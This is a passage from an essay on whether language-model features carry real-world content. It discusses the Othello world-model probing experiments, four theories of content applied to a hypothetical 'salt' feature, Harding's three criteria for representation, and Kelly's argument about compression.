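The experiments with Othello showed that a model used what the researchers found in it, which the colour study with BERT and the map probes did not show. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, it predicted an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

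The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Small neural networks got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained copy of the model. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, a black disc has the value 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Black and white discs both average zero, so a linear probe for colour has little to distinguish them by. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked almost perfectly.

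Both teams also changed the represented board while the model was running. In their main test, Li and colleagues flipped one disc in the activations and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this shows the model uses its representation of the board and does not merely contain it.

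Later results are more mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues retrained an Othello model to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the real ones. This suggests that the model had learned to group positions by the moves they allow, and relied less on the exact positions. The researchers also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

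Othello is also a weak test of whether content is about anything beyond text. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so there were no physical boards for the model to represent. The list of moves completely determines the position, so one could describe the board features as a summary of the text. Texts about salt are different because they do not determine what salt is like.

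The three kinds of experiment show that relations in a model can match relations outside it, and the Othello results show that the model can depend on the match. But none of these results shows what makes the match a case of representation. Other things could have the same structure, as with the circle of weekdays. Newman's objection also applies unless we specify which relations count.

### Four accounts of a feature for salt

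Williams and colleagues distinguish the question of which pattern carries a content from the question of whether the content concerns real things or only how words are distributed. Answering the second question requires a theory of what fixes content. Suppose a chat model has a feature that is active on texts about table salt in several languages and makes the model more likely to mention sodium. The feature is also occasionally active when a recipe mentions white crystals that turn out to be sugar. The table shows how four theories of content would treat this feature.

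| Account | The feature is about salt if | Its activity in the sugar recipe is an error if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal information | Salt affects what people write, which affects the feature | Some further rule excludes sugar |
| Function | Training preserved it because it carried information about salt | Tracking sugar was not part of its function |
| Structural resemblance | Its relations to other features match salt's relations to other things | Its position matches that of salt, not sugar |
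| Inferential role | It supports the conclusions that follow from something's being salt | It leads to conclusions that are false of sugar |

Causal information is the easiest condition to meet but does the least to determine content. If 90 of every 100 activations of a feature concern salt, 6 sugar and 4 seawater, the feature carries information about all three. These numbers alone don't make the 6 activations for sugar mistakes, because the feature might represent "salt, sugar or seawater". The feature also carries information about the word "salt", which is closer to it in the causal chain than the substance is.

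Function can explain why the activations for sugar are mistakes. But training may have preserved the feature because it tracked sodium chloride, or whatever raters call salt, or white seasonings in recipes, and the training data has few cases where one of these occurs without the others. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts, because models develop under such unusual pressures. In that case, "salt" would be only the nearest English word for what the feature represents.

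On both of these accounts, the feature could be about salt even if the model had no feature for pepper or sugar, which suits the atomist. Structural resemblance suits the holist, because the feature's content depends on its place among the others. The content is still about something outside the model, as the Spanish map was. But several substances might fit the same place. Potassium chloride, which people use as a salt substitute, is also white, soluble and salty, and a model trained on few texts about chemistry might have no relation that distinguishes it from salt.

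### Inferential role

Wolfendale explains meaning through inference, following the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. This approach begins with whole sentences, rather than with individual signs as Saussure did, because only sentences can serve as reasons for one another. A word's meaning is what it contributes to the inferences people can make with sentences that contain it. Some of these are material inferences, which depend on the meanings of the words and need no extra premise. For example, "Today is Tuesday" supports "Tomorrow is Wednesday", and "This is table salt" supports "This contains sodium" and rules out "This is pure sugar".

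Language also has moves that connect it to the world. Someone who tastes soup and says "It's too salty" makes what Sellars called a language-entry move, and someone who hears this and adds water makes a language-exit move. Wolfendale thinks inference matters most because it ties the other moves together. A blind biologist may not be able to recognise a tiger by sight but has to know that tigers are animals. A parrot that says "That's red!" whenever it sees something red doesn't know what "red" means, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured and not green.

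The parrot example weakens the earlier comparison between features and a smoke alarm. The parrot and the alarm each respond reliably to one thing, and would do so even if no other signal existed. An inferentialist would say this is not enough to have the concept of red or of smoke. An atomist can answer that a signal may carry simpler content than a concept does, so the two sides may be describing different kinds of content.

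A text-only model is somewhat like the blind biologist, except that it lacks every sense. It can still connect "salt" with "sodium" and "soluble" in its answers. Wolfendale's main concern is that language models learn implications and connotations together. Salt may call to mind sailors, wounds or dry humour, but none of these follows from a jar containing salt. He suggests that training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, helps separate implications from connotations. If he is right that models learn both together, nearness between vectors is a poor guide to inferential role, because it reflects both kinds of association.

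Inferential role is the clearest example of why relational content need not be empty. One can infer both A and B from "A and B", but neither from "A or B" alone. These relations are enough to give "and" and "or" definite and different meanings, although neither word stands for an object. If "salt" works in a similar way, its content consists of relations but is still specific enough to make some claims about salt correct and others incorrect. In that case, the identity reading of the differential claim could be true and representations would still have content.

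It is less clear that inference alone connects "salt" with the substance. Coelho Mollo and Millière think inference can account for the meaning of logical words but of few others. Wolfendale agrees that meaning takes more than inference, and says that even the most abstract physics needs contact with the world. He also argues that very different systems can share a concept. A person who lifts boxes and a network that estimates weights from videos can both have the concept of being heavier, provided that what they say fits the rule that heavier things are harder to move, other things being equal. A language model that takes part in the same conversations might share the concept too, with people and cameras supplying the observations.

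### Harding's three criteria

Researchers can test a feature without first choosing among these accounts. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding connected each criterion to a test that uses probes.

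The salt feature passes the information test if its activity predicts whether a text is about salt better than suitable controls do. The texts should include some that describe salt without naming it, such as one about what remains when seawater dries, and others that use the word for something else, such as the SALT arms treaties. To test use, researchers would remove the information and check whether the model does worse on questions about salt in particular. To test misrepresentation, they would make the feature active while the model reads about a jar of sugar. If the model then says that the jar's contents include sodium and would make coffee salty, it is treating the sugar as salt. Such mistakes would also show that the feature has part of the inferential role of "salt".

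The board features in the Othello model do well on all three tests, since flipping a disc in the model's representation makes it play as if the board were different. Other candidates do less well. The feature for the name "Sid" in GPT-2 was highly informative, but removing it had little effect, and it is unclear whether the model used the direction that best detected truth across domains.

Passing all three tests would be good evidence that the model has a representation, but it would not settle what the representation is about. The researcher chooses a property and labels texts for it, but "contains salt" and "is something people would describe as salt" would get nearly the same labels. We would still need one of the four accounts to choose between them.

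### What compression loses

Kelly raises a different doubt about models' connection to the world, arguing that training compresses texts in a way that keeps their recurring statistical structure but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. Suppose thousands of bakers record how much salt they put in each batch of bread. A model may learn that salt is usually about 2% of the flour's weight, but not which baker measured what. It can still write "we measured 2.1% on Tuesday" without basing the sentence on any measurement. Kelly concludes that better prediction alone can't turn such sentences into evidence.

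This is a good argument about whether to trust a model's output, but a weaker one for the claim that the model's content is not about the world. A person who can't remember where they learned that salt contains sodium still has a belief about salt, and it may be true. On the causal and functional accounts, whether a model's state is about salt depends on whether salt affected the texts and whether training preserved the resulting state for the right reason. The model doesn't have to be able to trace the state back to a particular text.

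Kelly's argument is stronger for content about particular things. Many different texts can support a feature for salt, so losing the link to any one of them matters little. But a figure for the amount of salt in one baker's Tuesday batch may come from a single record. Once the link to that record is lost, nothing in the model may connect the figure to that batch rather than another. The link can be restored if the record is in the prompt or the model can look it up, but it then comes from the text rather than the compressed weights.
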